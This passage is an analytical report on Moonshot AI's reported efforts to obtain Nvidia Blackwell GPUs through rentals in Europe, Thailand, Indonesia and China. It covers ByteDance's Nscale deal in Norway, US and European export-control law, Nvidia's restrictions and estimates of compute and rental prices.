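Moonshot's question about training clusters was probably about K4. Rahmoune reported in *IA : malgré Trump, Moonshot veut s'offrir les meilleurs GPU NVIDIA* (2026) that the company wanted as many of the latest Nvidia GPUs as it could get for that model. If K4 had twice K3's active parameters, 8,000 B200s could have completed the main training run in roughly two to four months. In its work on other Chinese developers, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, assumes that companies use most of a model's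 research computing several months before release. If Moonshot followed that pattern, a cluster rented in November would have led to a release around mid-2027.

European GPUs could have helped with K4 even if Moonshot had used them only for inference. Any inference it moved to Europe would have freed GPUs elsewhere for training, without the risk of exposing K4's unreleased parameters in Europe.

K4 will also need more inference capacity once it is finished. If it is twice the size of K3 and Moonshot stores it in the same format, it will take up about 3.1 terabytes, more than the eight B300s in one server can hold. Each copy would need at least two servers, so 8,000 GPUs could run no more than 500 copies.

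## ByteDance's rented chips in Norway and the European setting

A Chinese company was renting Blackwell GPUs in Europe a year and a half before CNBC reported Moonshot's plans. Spring, a Singapore subsidiary of TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance, agreed in May 2025 to rent 2,304 Nvidia B200s from Nscale at a data center in Glomfjord, in northern Norway. The Financial Times revealed the arrangement on 23 September 2026, five days after Nscale filed a prospectus to list its shares in New York.

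### The Glomfjord contract

The contract helped Nscale get a $105 million loan to buy the chips, according to Seglsten (2026), in *Tiktok-eier utnytter smutthull ved Nscales datasenter i Norge*. Dina (2026), in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*, dates the loan agreement to 12 June 2025 and a revised version to 22 September, with the Australian bank Macquarie as agent. The loan comes to about $45,600 for each of the 2,304 GPUs. At $2.52 an hour, the neocloud price SemiAnalysis gives for the newer B300, the GPUs would bring in about $51 million a year, so roughly two years of rent would cover the loan before interest and running costs. The press accounts don't give the actual rent or the length of the lease.

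Spring paid Nscale about $24 million in 2025, 73% of Nscale's $33 million revenue. At $2.52 per chip per hour, that would rent the whole cluster for a little under six months, which fits with service starting around mid-2025.

It is less clear what ByteDance did with the chips. Apple's and Google's app stores list Spring as the developer of Trae, a coding tool, and Dola, ByteDance's AI assistant for markets outside China. Running those two products would be an obvious use for GPUs in Norway, but ByteDance could also have used the GPUs to train models.

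Under the headquarters rule, Nscale would have needed a US license to sell the GPUs to Spring, but Seglsten and Dina both report that renting them was legal. The case also bears directly on whether chips that a neocloud buys to fill a Chinese contract are "for" the Chinese customer, because Nscale borrowed the money for these GPUs on the strength of its contract with Spring. If BIS had considered the chips to be for Spring, the original sale to Nscale would have needed a license. But according to Faisal (2026), in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs*, Bloomberg reported only that Nscale would have to apply for a license to continue when BIS tightened the rules in November 2026. This gives some support to the view that the chips were for Nscale.

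### What Nscale told investors

In April 2025, Nscale cited a pending partnership with ByteDance as it sought to raise about $2.7 billion privately, according to an offering document described in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Nscale Chases ByteDance Deal and $1.8 Billion in Debt* (2025). GuruFocus' *Startup Nscale Aims for $2.7 Billion AI Play* adds that Nscale expected a $2 billion contract for GB200 chips in Norway.

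DatacenterDynamics reported that ByteDance confirmed the discussions but said the figure "significantly overstates the scale of any possible cooperation". ByteDance was right about the first contract, since even a five-year lease of 2,304 GPUs at $2.52 an hour would be worth only about $250 million, an eighth of what Nscale had told investors to expect.

Seventeen months later, Nscale left ByteDance out of its public prospectus. It warned that it depended on "a limited number of our customers" but did not name the largest. Spring's name appears in the Macquarie loan agreement, which Nscale had attached to an earlier draft of its filing. According to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026), the agreement describes Spring only as a significant customer. The Financial Times connected Spring to ByteDance through people close to Nscale and Singapore records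 that link Spring to ByteDance employees.

US accounting rules require a company to disclose when one customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer, so leaving out the name did not breach them. Investors might still reasonably have wanted to know that the customer was Chinese, since a change in US export policy could end the contract.

Nscale's business with ByteDance seems to have grown in 2026. Dina cites Fortune's finding that Nscale's largest customer provided 52% of its revenue in the first half of the year, or about $73 million. At $2.52 an hour, that would pay for about 6,700 GPUs for six months, nearly three times the number in Glomfjord. Nscale again did not name the customer. Faisal writes that Nscale expects this customer's share to fall below 20% as contracts with Microsoft and the US AI developer Anthropic grow, which suggests that the customer is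 neither of them. It is most likely ByteDance, especially as ByteDance also rents capacity from Nscale in Iceland.

By December, Nscale had about $3 billion in leasing deals with Chinese companies, including ByteDance and Tencent. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) attributes the figure to unnamed Financial Times sources. According to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026), the deals are at different stages, and Tencent's share is for about 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia. The total therefore shows how much Chinese business Nscale was pursuing, but doesn't measure how many GPUs Chinese companies were using in Europe.

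### Why a young neocloud would want ByteDance

A neocloud has to pay for its GPUs before it can earn anything from them. A new company rarely has the cash, and lenders want evidence that someone will rent the chips, such as a signed contract with a large customer. City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit* describes a later loan of this kind, which Nscale could draw on as it installed GPUs for customers that had already signed contracts.

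ByteDance was a good match for Nscale, which had split off from a cryptocurrency-mining business in early 2024 and had little record of running AI clusters. ByteDance could not buy Blackwell chips, so it had more reason to take a chance on a new supplier than a large American company, which could buy its own GPUs or rent from a more established provider. It was also large enough for a bank to trust it to pay rent for years. DatacenterDynamics cites a report in The Information that ByteDance planned to spend up to $7 billion on access to Nvidia chips in 2025.

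Larger deals soon followed. In September 2025 Nscale raised $1.1 billion from investors including Nvidia and the Norwegian company Aker, according to Bloomberg Government's *UK's Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). In October it announced a contract with Microsoft for about 200,000 GPUs. Morales credits the ByteDance deal with helping Nscale win its later contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic. This is plausible, since the deal gave Nscale revenue and a working Blackwell cluster to show other customers. But Nscale might have won those contracts anyway, because it had access to cheap Norwegian hydropower when AI companies were short of data centers, and Aker had announced a joint project with it in July.

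### What the operator risks

Nvidia can hurt a neocloud more than any single customer can, because a neocloud cannot get Blackwell chips without Nvidia's consent. Nscale also depends on Nvidia for money. Nvidia owns more than 5% of the company and agreed in September 2026 to invest another $1 billion, according to *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%* (杨, 2026). Nvidia first invested four months after the Spring contract, so if it knew about the Chinese business, that evidently did not deter it at that stage.

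Nvidia had become stricter by the time Moonshot made its request. In July 2026 it removed more than half of the companies from its list of approved Asian buyers, according to *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026). On 3 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was telling cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. Nvidia gave the instruction verbally and applied it only to new contracts, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied this. Nscale would have been well over such a limit in 2025, when one Chinese group provided 73% of its revenue.

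After the US remote access rule took effect, companies that sell Nvidia chips went further and told neoclouds they would not supply GPUs if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report retold in Stan (2026), *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter. If sellers enforce that condition, a neocloud that leases to even one Chinese company could lose the GPU supply it needs to grow.

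Lenders face a different problem, because a government can suddenly end the Chinese customer's contract that they accept as security. Faisal reports that Macquarie, as a precaution, required Nscale to monitor how Spring used the chips and to report suspicious configurations. The bank may have had in mind BIS's warning about military uses, issued a month before the loan.

Monitoring does not protect a lender against a change in the law. 中财网's *美AI芯片管制升级威胁Nscale数十亿融资扩张* (2026) reports that Macquarie has lent Nscale $332 million in connection with ByteDance and could demand early repayment if the new US controls end that business. The loan is more than twice Nscale's revenue for the first half of 2026. Nscale says it has enough cash and could find other customers. It is believable that Nscale could find them, since AI companies still want more GPUs, but they might pay less or take months to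 sign.

An established neocloud also has relationships with American customers to protect. Microsoft and Anthropic account for 85% of Nscale's $103 billion in contracts, according to *英伟达投的AI算力公司，冲刺美股IPO* in the Chinese newspaper 证券时报 (2026). The reported Chinese deals are worth about 3% of that sum. None of the accounts of the ByteDance contract mentions an objection from either company. Moonshot would be a more awkward customer than ByteDance for a neocloud that also serves Anthropic, because the White House has accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model.

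Faisal writes that the Financial Times identified the suppliers of Nscale's Glomfjord site as Aivres and Kaytus, subsidiaries of the Chinese technology group Inspur. The US Commerce Department has blacklisted Inspur, though not these two subsidiaries, over allegations that the group supplied the Chinese military. In November Nscale told regulators that it was reviewing its ties to a blacklisted company, which it did not name.

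The ByteDance contract made sense for Nscale in May 2025, when it had almost no revenue to lose. By November 2026, an operator of Nscale's size had far more to lose from a similar deal with Moonshot. A smaller neocloud might still have found such a deal attractive, but it would have been less likely to have 8,000 Blackwell GPUs.

### Who could supply 8,000 GPUs

The sites below are included only to give a sense of how large Moonshot's request was, and nothing connects the request to them. The figures for Portugal, England and Narvik come from Nscale (2025).

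| Nscale site | Blackwell GPUs | Customer | 8,000 GPUs as a share of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glomfjord, Norway | 2,304 | ByteDance | 347% |
| Sines, Portugal | about 12,600, from early 2026 | Microsoft | 63% |
| Loughton, England | about 23,000, from early 2027 | Microsoft | 35% |
| Narvik, Norway | about 52,000 | Microsoft | 15% |

Moonshot wanted about three and a half times as many GPUs as ByteDance rented in Glomfjord. The three larger sites could hold 8,000, but Nscale had promised Microsoft all the GPUs it announced there. 杨 reports that Microsoft took more than 30,000 additional Nvidia chips at Narvik in April 2026.

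Finding available GPUs would probably have been harder for Moonshot than getting them installed. Nscale had 50,000 GPUs running worldwide in mid-November 2026, up from 25,000 at the end of August, according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026). At that rate, a large neocloud adds 8,000 in less than a month. But it usually signs customers long before the chips arrive, because it needs their contracts to borrow money. A newcomer like Moonshot would have had to find an operator whose customer had withdrawn, or one that had bought chips without having a customer for them.

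Nebius has GB300s in Finland and describes the site as Europe's first working installation of the GB300 NVL72, a rack that connects 72 GPUs so closely that they can act as one. Providing 8,000 GPUs would take 112 of these racks, but Nebius does not say how many it has there.

Nvidia's reported limit would have further reduced the number of operators that could supply Moonshot. If the limit applied to GPUs, an operator would have needed about 16,300 in total to rent 8,000 to Moonshot and stay below 49%. An operator with other Chinese customers would have needed more.

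These figures cover only part of the supply, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run data centers in Europe, as do other neoclouds. They still suggest that few European operators could have offered Moonshot 8,000 Blackwell GPUs in one place at short notice. For inference alone, Moonshot would have had more choice, because it could have split the order among several sites.

### What European law required

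European law did much less than US law to restrict such rentals. The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021 requires a license to export listed goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Renting a GPU in Portugal to someone in Beijing is not an export of the chip, because the chip stays in the EU.

Sending listed software or technology abroad electronically counts as an export under the regulation. This could matter if Moonshot trained a model in Europe and then downloaded its parameters to Beijing. But the EU's list had no entry for AI model parameters when Spring signed its contract in 2025.

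The EU regulation also covers "technical assistance" related to listed items, a broad term that might include renting out GPUs. Even if it does, an operator would need a license only if the authorities told it that the items might be used for weapons of mass destruction or certain military purposes. An operator that knew of such a use would have to notify the authorities. Serving Kimi to ordinary customers would not count as such a use.

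UK export law similarly focuses on goods that leave the country and on software or technology that a company sends abroad. Since 2022 it has also had special controls on items for military use in China. Norway is outside the EU but uses the EU's list of dual-use goods. Its Export Control Act of 1987 also lets the government require licenses for services that could help develop another country's military capability. That gave Norway a more direct way to restrict rentals than the EU had, but only for rentals with a military connection.

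Sanctions could have stopped a rental. The EU, the UK and Norway all forbid companies to provide money or other economic resources to people and organizations on their sanctions lists, and that ban could cover renting out GPUs. Neither ByteDance nor Spring was on those lists when they made their deal with Nscale. In October 2025 the EU also banned the supply of AI and high-performance computing services to Russia. It could presumably impose a similar ban on China if its member states agreed, without redefining what an export is.

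To comply with sanctions, an operator has to know who its customers are and who owns them. But European law did not require neoclouds to investigate every customer the way banks must under money-laundering rules. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires cloud and data center companies to manage security risks and report serious incidents. Norway has required data center operators to register with its communications authority since 2025. These rules concern the operator's security more than what its customers do with the computing power. Macquarie's loan conditions required closer monitoring of Spring than any of these rules.

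The EU AI Act would have mattered more to Moonshot than to its data center provider. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU have had to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever the models were trained. Some open-weight models are exempt from some of these duties, but not if they pose a "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training K3 probably took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, so Moonshot would also have to test it for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

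Those duties would apply even if Moonshot offered K3 to European customers from a server in Beijing. Renting GPUs in Europe would not add to them, and training a model there would not trigger them unless Moonshot offered the model in the EU. A neocloud that only rents out the hardware is not the model's provider, so the AI Act gave it little reason to refuse Moonshot.

### Official reactions

Seglsten and Faisal quote no British, Norwegian or EU official on the ByteDance contract. Nscale declined to comment in November 2026 because companies preparing to list their shares must limit their public statements. ByteDance did not immediately respond. The Norwegian state has a financial interest in Nscale's success, though not in Glomfjord. Norway's export credit agency, Eksfin, was among the lenders that committed $790 million to the Narvik site in May 2026, according to Nscale (2026).

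After the US announced its new rule, Norwegian newspapers also covered Bitdeer, which owns a data center in Tydal in central Norway. Valle (2026), in *Nye amerikanske KI-restriksjoner kan ramme norske datasentre*, reports that the dispute could draw in Bitdeer because of a data center it plans in Malaysia, where Tencent will probably be the largest customer.

Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she was not aware of the report of an Nvidia limit on Chinese customers, but hoped that companies from every country would get a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory business environment".

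## Moonshot's reported access in Thailand and Indonesia

Most Chinese companies that rented Nvidia chips abroad did so in places closer to China than Europe is. In *英伟达叫停东南亚四国发货*, 大G看科技 (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that by the end of 2026 Chinese companies would have remote access to computing power equal to 1.05 million Nvidia H100s, three-quarters of it in Southeast Asia. Moonshot reportedly looked for chips there too, first in Thailand and later in Indonesia.

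### The accusation about Thailand

In his 22 July post on X, White House official Michael Kratsios wrote that Moonshot "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", and he thought it had probably done so to train its models (quoted in full in Quartz, 2026).

Kratsios claimed that Moonshot had acquired servers and that it had accessed GB300s in Thailand, but some news reports merged the two claims. Chiacu, writing for Reuters, reported that Moonshot had acquired the servers and used them in Thailand. Kratsios's wording doesn't specify where the acquired servers were or who owned the GB300s in Thailand. Ferreira kept the claims separate, writing that Moonshot was accused of buying Blackwell systems and renting time on foreign clouds. This is closer to Kratsios's post, although "accessed" doesn't necessarily mean "rented".

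Kratsios apparently published no shipping records, contracts or chip counts to support either claim. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, notes that Kratsios also gave no evidence that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model. He may have relied on intelligence he could not release, but in that case outsiders have only his word.

OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions* cites three people familiar with the matter who said that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. That fits Kratsios's guess about the purpose, but it doesn't establish that the training took place in Thailand or that Moonshot owned any of the chips.

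The Thai cluster would not have needed to be very large for K3's main training run. If that run would take about 30 days on 8,000 B200s, it needs 240,000 GPU-days. About 2,700 GPUs of similar speed could complete it in three months, not many more than the 2,304 that ByteDance rented in Glomfjord.

### Owning the servers or using someone else's

Under the headquarters rule, acquiring the servers would almost certainly have been illegal, wherever the seller delivered them. Moonshot could have been liable as well as the seller, because US export regulations forbid anyone from buying or using a controlled item knowing that its sale broke the rules.

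Using GB300s in a Thai company's data center was probably legal in July 2026, for the same reason as renting them in Europe. OODA Loop says that Chinese companies might be allowed to use Nvidia chips in Thailand. Members of Congress who wanted to stop such rentals were seeking new powers to do so. In February, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described growing interest in Congress in restricting remote access, which suggests that existing rules did not already prohibit it.

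Whether Moonshot broke US rules in Thailand therefore depends mostly on who owned the chips and how they got there. If a Thai operator bought them for its own business and rented them to several customers, Moonshot's use was probably lawful. If Moonshot owned them through a subsidiary or a front company, whoever supplied them needed a license. Even a rental could have been a violation if the operator obtained the chips illegally and Moonshot knew it. Kratsios's post doesn't settle any of this, so his claim about Thailand could be true even if Moonshot broke no US rule there.

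### Replies from Moonshot, Nvidia, China and Thailand

Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia initially responded to the claims about chips, though Moonshot may have commented later. In August, Asia Tech Review's *Alibaba, Moonshot and the US government squabble over what trained Kimi K3* presented the three as giving competing accounts, but the article itself says Moonshot used Nvidia chips.

Moonshot's early silence is weak evidence of whether it obtained the chips legally. Even if it had rented them legally, naming the operator would have invited US pressure on a supplier it needed, though it would have had a stronger reason to stay silent if it had bought them illegally.

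Stan reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, favored embracing Chinese AI over banning it. His opinion about policy doesn't indicate whether Nvidia's chips had reached Moonshot.

The Chinese government focused on distillation. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* quotes a Chinese official urging Americans to "respect the facts, discard prejudice" and stop smearing China's AI industry. China's Ministry of Commerce later denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, and also argued that distillation was common in both countries. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation published by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, calls this the first direct Chinese government response to the accusation against Moonshot.

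No Thai company or agency seems to have answered Kratsios publicly. He apparently named no operator, so no particular company had to defend itself. But Thai officials were already worried about the country's reputation. The Nation, a Thai newspaper, reported in May that the Board of Investment and the Customs Department would work together to stop companies from smuggling advanced chips through Thailand to China. Thairath Online wrote that allegations against another company, OBON Corp., might lead the US to again consider restricting chip exports to the region, as it had several times before. Smuggling chips into China differs from renting them out in Thailand, but US officials who suspected smuggling had more reason to distrust the rentals.

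### The threat of sanctions

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Moonshot before Kratsios published his accusation. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reported the threat on 21 July, the day before Kratsios's post. Bessent made it on Fox Business, according to posttoday's *สหรัฐสลิ้งแตก ขู่แบน Moonshot AI ข้อหาสกัดข้อมูลจาก Claude* (2026), and on X, according to China Money Network. He said the government was considering sanctions and a trade blacklist for Chinese companies that stole intellectual property through distillation. According to Thairath Online, he made these penalties conditional on the government confirming the violations. The threat was about copying American models, so it doesn't show that the Treasury thought Moonshot's use of chips in Thailand was illegal.

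The blacklist was probably the Entity List, which BIS runs. Suppliers need a license to send US-controlled goods, software or technology to a company on it. A listing would have made little difference to Moonshot's ability to buy Blackwell chips, which already required a license. It might not have stopped rentals in July either, though many operators would have avoided a listed customer anyway. Treasury sanctions could have hurt Moonshot more, because blocking its property would have barred American companies from doing business with it.

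As of July, the government had not decided whether to add Moonshot to the list. An administration official told The Information that discussions were "preliminary", although BIS was already investigating. The accusation against Moonshot followed a similar one in February, when an official said the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained a model on Nvidia's most advanced chips.

Moonshot's later dealings suggest that it was not under Treasury sanctions for at least the first month. If it had been, its August talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google could not have led to a legal deal. In November it was still arranging to rent Blackwell chips. 박 (2026), in *중기업, 엔비디아 칩 수급난… AI 반도체 공급망 구축 박차*, attributes the end of its Indonesian deal to the remote access rule and mentions no sanctions or listing. This indirect evidence does not show whether BIS is still preparing a case over the servers.

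### The Indonesian deal

The Information, citing two sources, reported on 19 November that Moonshot had scrapped a $150 million agreement to use Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data center. 박's retelling adds that the agreement was with an unnamed Indonesian cloud company and covered B300 chips, which Moonshot was to start using as early as 2027.

The price gives a rough idea of the number of GPUs. At $2.52 an hour, the neocloud price for a B300, $150 million would rent about 6,800 GPUs for one year, 3,400 for two or 2,300 for three. At the $80,000 or more per processor that Tencent reportedly agreed to pay in Japan, the same amount would cover at most about 1,900 GPUs. The lower figures are more likely, because operators usually want leases of several years.

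An earlier Indonesian rental was of similar size. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports that the telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison bought 32 GB200 racks with 2,304 GPUs for about $100 million, but only after it had found a customer, the Chinese startup INF Tech. If Moonshot's supplier worked the same way, it may not have had the B300s yet, which would explain why Moonshot was going to wait until 2027.

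The purpose of the Indonesian deal is unclear. With 2,300 B300s, Moonshot could have run about 35 copies of K3, each on 64 GPUs. Training a K4 with twice K3's active parameters on the same GPUs would have taken about seven months, assuming 30 trillion training tokens. Inference or smaller experiments are therefore the more likely use, unless the lease was short and the cluster much larger.

### Why Moonshot dropped it

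Moonshot probably abandoned the deal mainly because of the new US rule. BIS announced the rule on 16 November, and Moonshot had dropped the deal by the time The Information published its report three days later. The rule requires a license to rent out computing power above a limit that 大G看科技 puts at about 330 B200s. The deal was clearly over that limit, because at the neocloud price Moonshot would have needed about 20 years to spend $150 million on so few GPUs.

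*US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule also named Indonesia, along with Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil, as a country with an "unacceptable risk of diversion". Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips there. Moonshot's supplier might therefore have needed one license to get the B300s and another to rent them to Moonshot. It's unclear from the cancellation which requirement mattered more.

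Moonshot also did not wait to see whether BIS would approve the rental. It may have expected a refusal, or it may not have wanted its supplier to tell BIS, which was already investigating Moonshot, how it planned to use the chips. The company was also preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong, where investors might not have welcomed a $150 million commitment that depended on US permission.

US pressure could end a rental even without a rule. 大G看科技 cites a report that Tencent lost a five-year lease with Oracle, an American company, in early November, before BIS announced the restrictions. The lease covered about 100,000 advanced AI chips and was worth $7 billion. It reportedly collapsed about five weeks after signing, once US officials had raised concerns with Oracle. Moonshot's much smaller deal might have faced similar pressure, but it was cancelled so soon after the announcement that the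 rule is a better explanation.

The cancellation deprived Moonshot of future capacity, not GPUs it was already using, so it is weak evidence about rentals that were under way when the rule took effect. Operators of those rentals had 90 days to obtain a license. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, did say on 18 November that tighter US rules could disrupt work on the company's next AI model in the short term, 박 reports. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, also expected some short-term impact.

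### How they compare with the European request

| | Thailand | Indonesia | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Probably training, according to Kratsios | Unknown | Mainly inference, possibly training |
| Scale | Unknown | $150 million, perhaps 1,900 to 6,800 GPUs | At least 8,000 GPUs |
| Stage | Moonshot allegedly used the chips | Moonshot agreed a deal, then dropped it | Moonshot was in talks |
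| Basis | A named US official, without published evidence | Two sources cited by The Information | CNBC's report |

The European plan was probably the largest of the three. Renting 8,000 B300s for three years at the neocloud price would cost about $530 million, more than three times the value of the Indonesian deal. But if the Indonesian lease was for only one year, it would have provided nearly as many GPUs. The size of the Thai cluster is unknown.

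The evidence is strongest for Indonesia. The Information reported a price, a country and an outcome, and its two sources described an agreement that Moonshot had already reached. CNBC's report about Europe is also specific, but it concerns talks that might never have led to a contract. The accusation about Thailand is the most serious because it is the only one in which Moonshot allegedly used the chips, but it is also the hardest to check. Kratsios had access to government intelligence and made the claim under his own name, but he was also making a public case against Moonshot and left out the details needed to check it.

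The three accounts are consistent with one another. Moonshot wanted more Blackwell chips after releasing K3, and pursuing several suppliers at once would have made sense because any of them might withdraw. If K3's training relied on GPUs in Thailand, Moonshot had experience running large jobs in other companies' data centers before it approached anyone in Europe.

After 16 November, an operator in Europe could buy Blackwell chips more easily than one in Indonesia because BIS did not put European countries on its list of diversion risks, although the European operator would need a license to rent thousands of them to Moonshot. *英伟达收紧服务器供货，东南亚数据中心建设热潮预计降温* (王, 2026) quotes an AI chip specialist who doubted that Chinese companies could simply build replacement data centers in Europe or the Middle East. They would have to find land, pass environmental reviews and get Nvidia's approval, and BIS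 might add more countries to its list before they finished.

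## Moonshot's reported access inside China

Moonshot also obtained Nvidia chips from Chinese companies, according to two Bloomberg reports. In mid-2026, Bloomberg reported that Alibaba, one of Moonshot's largest investors, had supplied it with a cluster of about 20,000 chips. In November, Bloomberg described documents for a much smaller rental of B300 servers in Qingyang, a city in western China. Alibaba disputes what kind of chips it supplied, and Moonshot disputes the Qingyang documents altogether.

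### The Alibaba cluster

The Next Web, retelling the first report, writes that Moonshot trained K3 on the Alibaba cluster, which made up a substantial part of Moonshot's computing capacity. Alibaba expects the companies it invests in to use its cloud. K3 then outperformed Alibaba's own Qwen models on important benchmarks, which disappointed some people at Alibaba. Moonshot was depending on a direct competitor for many of its chips, which would have been a good reason to look for other suppliers.

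Several people close to Moonshot said the chips were H200s. Alibaba denied that and would not say what type they were, but it did not deny the 20,000-chip arrangement. According to Asia Tech Review, Alibaba confirmed only that it had rented some Nvidia capacity to Moonshot.

The type of chip matters because only some Nvidia chips could lawfully have been in China. One candidate is the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. The training times below use Nvidia's published 16-bit speeds and the same assumptions as the earlier estimates for K3.

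| Chip | Lawful in China by mid-2026? | K3's main training run on 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| H800 | Yes, if it arrived before the October 2023 limits took effect | 27 days |
| H20 | Yes, if it arrived before April 2025 or under a later license | 6 months |
| H200 | Only with a US license | 27 days |
| B200 or B300 | Only with a license that BIS would normally refuse | 12 days |

The chips could be licensed H200s, but the timing is tight. In April 2026 Reuters reported, in an article carried by The Standard, that no H200s had yet been shipped to China. The US and Chinese governments had approved the exports but disagreed about the conditions. By August, Asia Tech Review described H200s as available in China in limited quantities. Moonshot released K3 on 17 July, so Alibaba would have had about three months to receive and install 20,000 chips, and Moonshot would have had to finish training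 in the same period.

Any H200s that reached China earlier had probably been smuggled. Smuggling was happening on a large scale. Epoch AI cites a US indictment accusing Super Micro employees of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to a company that sent them on to China. Nothing in the accounts of the Alibaba deal connects it to that case.

The chips may also have been outside China. The Next Web says their location is unclear, and that Chinese cloud companies have sometimes used foreign-owned chips abroad and rented the capacity to customers at home. Alibaba could have supplied H200s or even Blackwells that way without owning them, which would have been legal under the common reading of the rules at the time. Asia Tech Review suggests that the chips were in Thailand. The Next Web treats the Alibaba cluster as separate from Moonshot's access to Blackwells in Southeast Asia. A person familiar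 with Moonshot confirmed that access but did not specify whether Moonshot rented or bought the chips.

Moonshot still seems most likely to have trained K3 on H200s. Several people close to the company named them, and Alibaba had an obvious reason to deny having chips that few Chinese companies could legally obtain. But based on their specifications, H800s would have trained K3 just as fast, and Alibaba's denial would be true if Moonshot had used them.

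If the chips were H200s, the cluster could do about as much 16-bit arithmetic as 8,800 B200s, and the 8,000 Blackwells that Moonshot wanted in Europe would have nearly doubled that capacity. If they were H20s, the cluster was equivalent to only about 1,300 B200s, and the European GPUs would have been six times as powerful.

### The Qingyang servers

The second Bloomberg report, published on 10 November, concerned 32 Super Micro servers with B300 chips. According to Stan, Moonshot signed a deal in August to rent them for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). Their owner was Lingmeixin, a Beijing company that describes itself on its website as a distributor of DJI drones. It had bought the servers from a liquor business that stocks Maotai and had only recently moved into AI. The documents don't show how the liquor business got them.

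Lingmeixin financed the purchase with a 200 million yuan ($30 million) loan from Beijing Zhongguancun Bank, using the servers and its contract with Moonshot as security. Bangkokbiznews (2026), a Thai business news site, adds that Lingmeixin and the bank signed two financing contracts on 4 August.

A drone distributor is an unusual owner for $65 million worth of AI computing, but fear of US sanctions could explain it. Reuters' sources said in April that many Chinese technology companies avoided holding Nvidia hardware on their own books for that reason. Sanctions would do less harm to a little-known owner with no American business.

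Moonshot said that the documents were inaccurate, that it had no business relationship with Lingmeixin and that it had not taken part in or approved the financing. Its denial about the financing could be true even if it was using the servers, since a company can borrow against a rental contract without involving the customer. The denial of any business relationship is harder to reconcile with the documents, unless Moonshot rented through an intermediary or Lingmeixin exaggerated its dealings with a famous customer to get the loan.

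Moonshot's name disappeared from the records in the official Chinese database after Bloomberg asked for comment on 3 November. Bloomberg's questions probably prompted the change, but the timing doesn't show whether someone was hiding a real customer or correcting a false entry.

Nvidia said the companies involved were not its customers and received no support from it. Super Micro said it did not do business with them and followed US export rules. Both statements are consistent with the documents, because Lingmeixin bought the servers from another Chinese company. Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had obtained a US license. Without one, exporting the servers to China was illegal. The reasoning that made rentals in Europe lawful would not have applied, because these chips were in China.

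The documents are better evidence than an anonymous tip, since a bank apparently relied on them to lend money. But financing records have limits. China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026) describes a different case, in which Reuters searched a Chinese central-bank registry and found records of servers that companies had pledged for loans. The records did not show when or how the servers had entered China, and the listed values did not necessarily represent new spending.

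### What 432 million yuan bought

The deal works out to 13.5 million yuan, or about $2.03 million, per server. Each server has eight GPUs, so the deal covers 256 GPUs at about $253,000 each. Stan reports Bloomberg's estimate that the price was roughly 350% above the going rate in the US, or four and a half times that rate.

That comparison depends on how long the rental lasts, and neither Stan nor Bangkokbiznews gives the term. The table shows the rent for different terms, assuming Moonshot paid in equal installments, and compares it with SemiAnalysis' neocloud price of $2.52 per GPU-hour.

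| Assumed term | Monthly rent per server | Rent per GPU-hour | Multiple of $2.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,125,000 yuan | $28.90 | 11.5 |
| 2 years | 562,500 yuan | $14.45 | 5.7 |
| 3 years | 375,000 yuan | $9.63 | 3.8 |
| 5 years | 225,000 yuan | $5.78 | 2.3 |

Bloomberg's figure matches a term of about two and a half years at that US price. The Standard reported that by April, rents in China had risen as high as 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, apparently for a whole server. A five-year lease in Qingyang would cost only 18% more per month than that, which would make the deal look much more ordinary by Chinese standards. A one-year lease would cost almost six times as much per month, which is hard to believe even in a very tight market.

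Bloomberg may instead have been comparing purchase prices. Bangkokbiznews treats the 432 million yuan as the value of the servers. A US price four and a half times lower would be $450,000 per server, not far from the $550,000 a B300 server cost in the US in April. But the size of the loan fits Stan's account better. The 200 million yuan works out at 6.25 million per server, a little less than the 7 million such a server cost in China in April. A lender might reasonably cover most of the purchase price and expect the rent to repay it.

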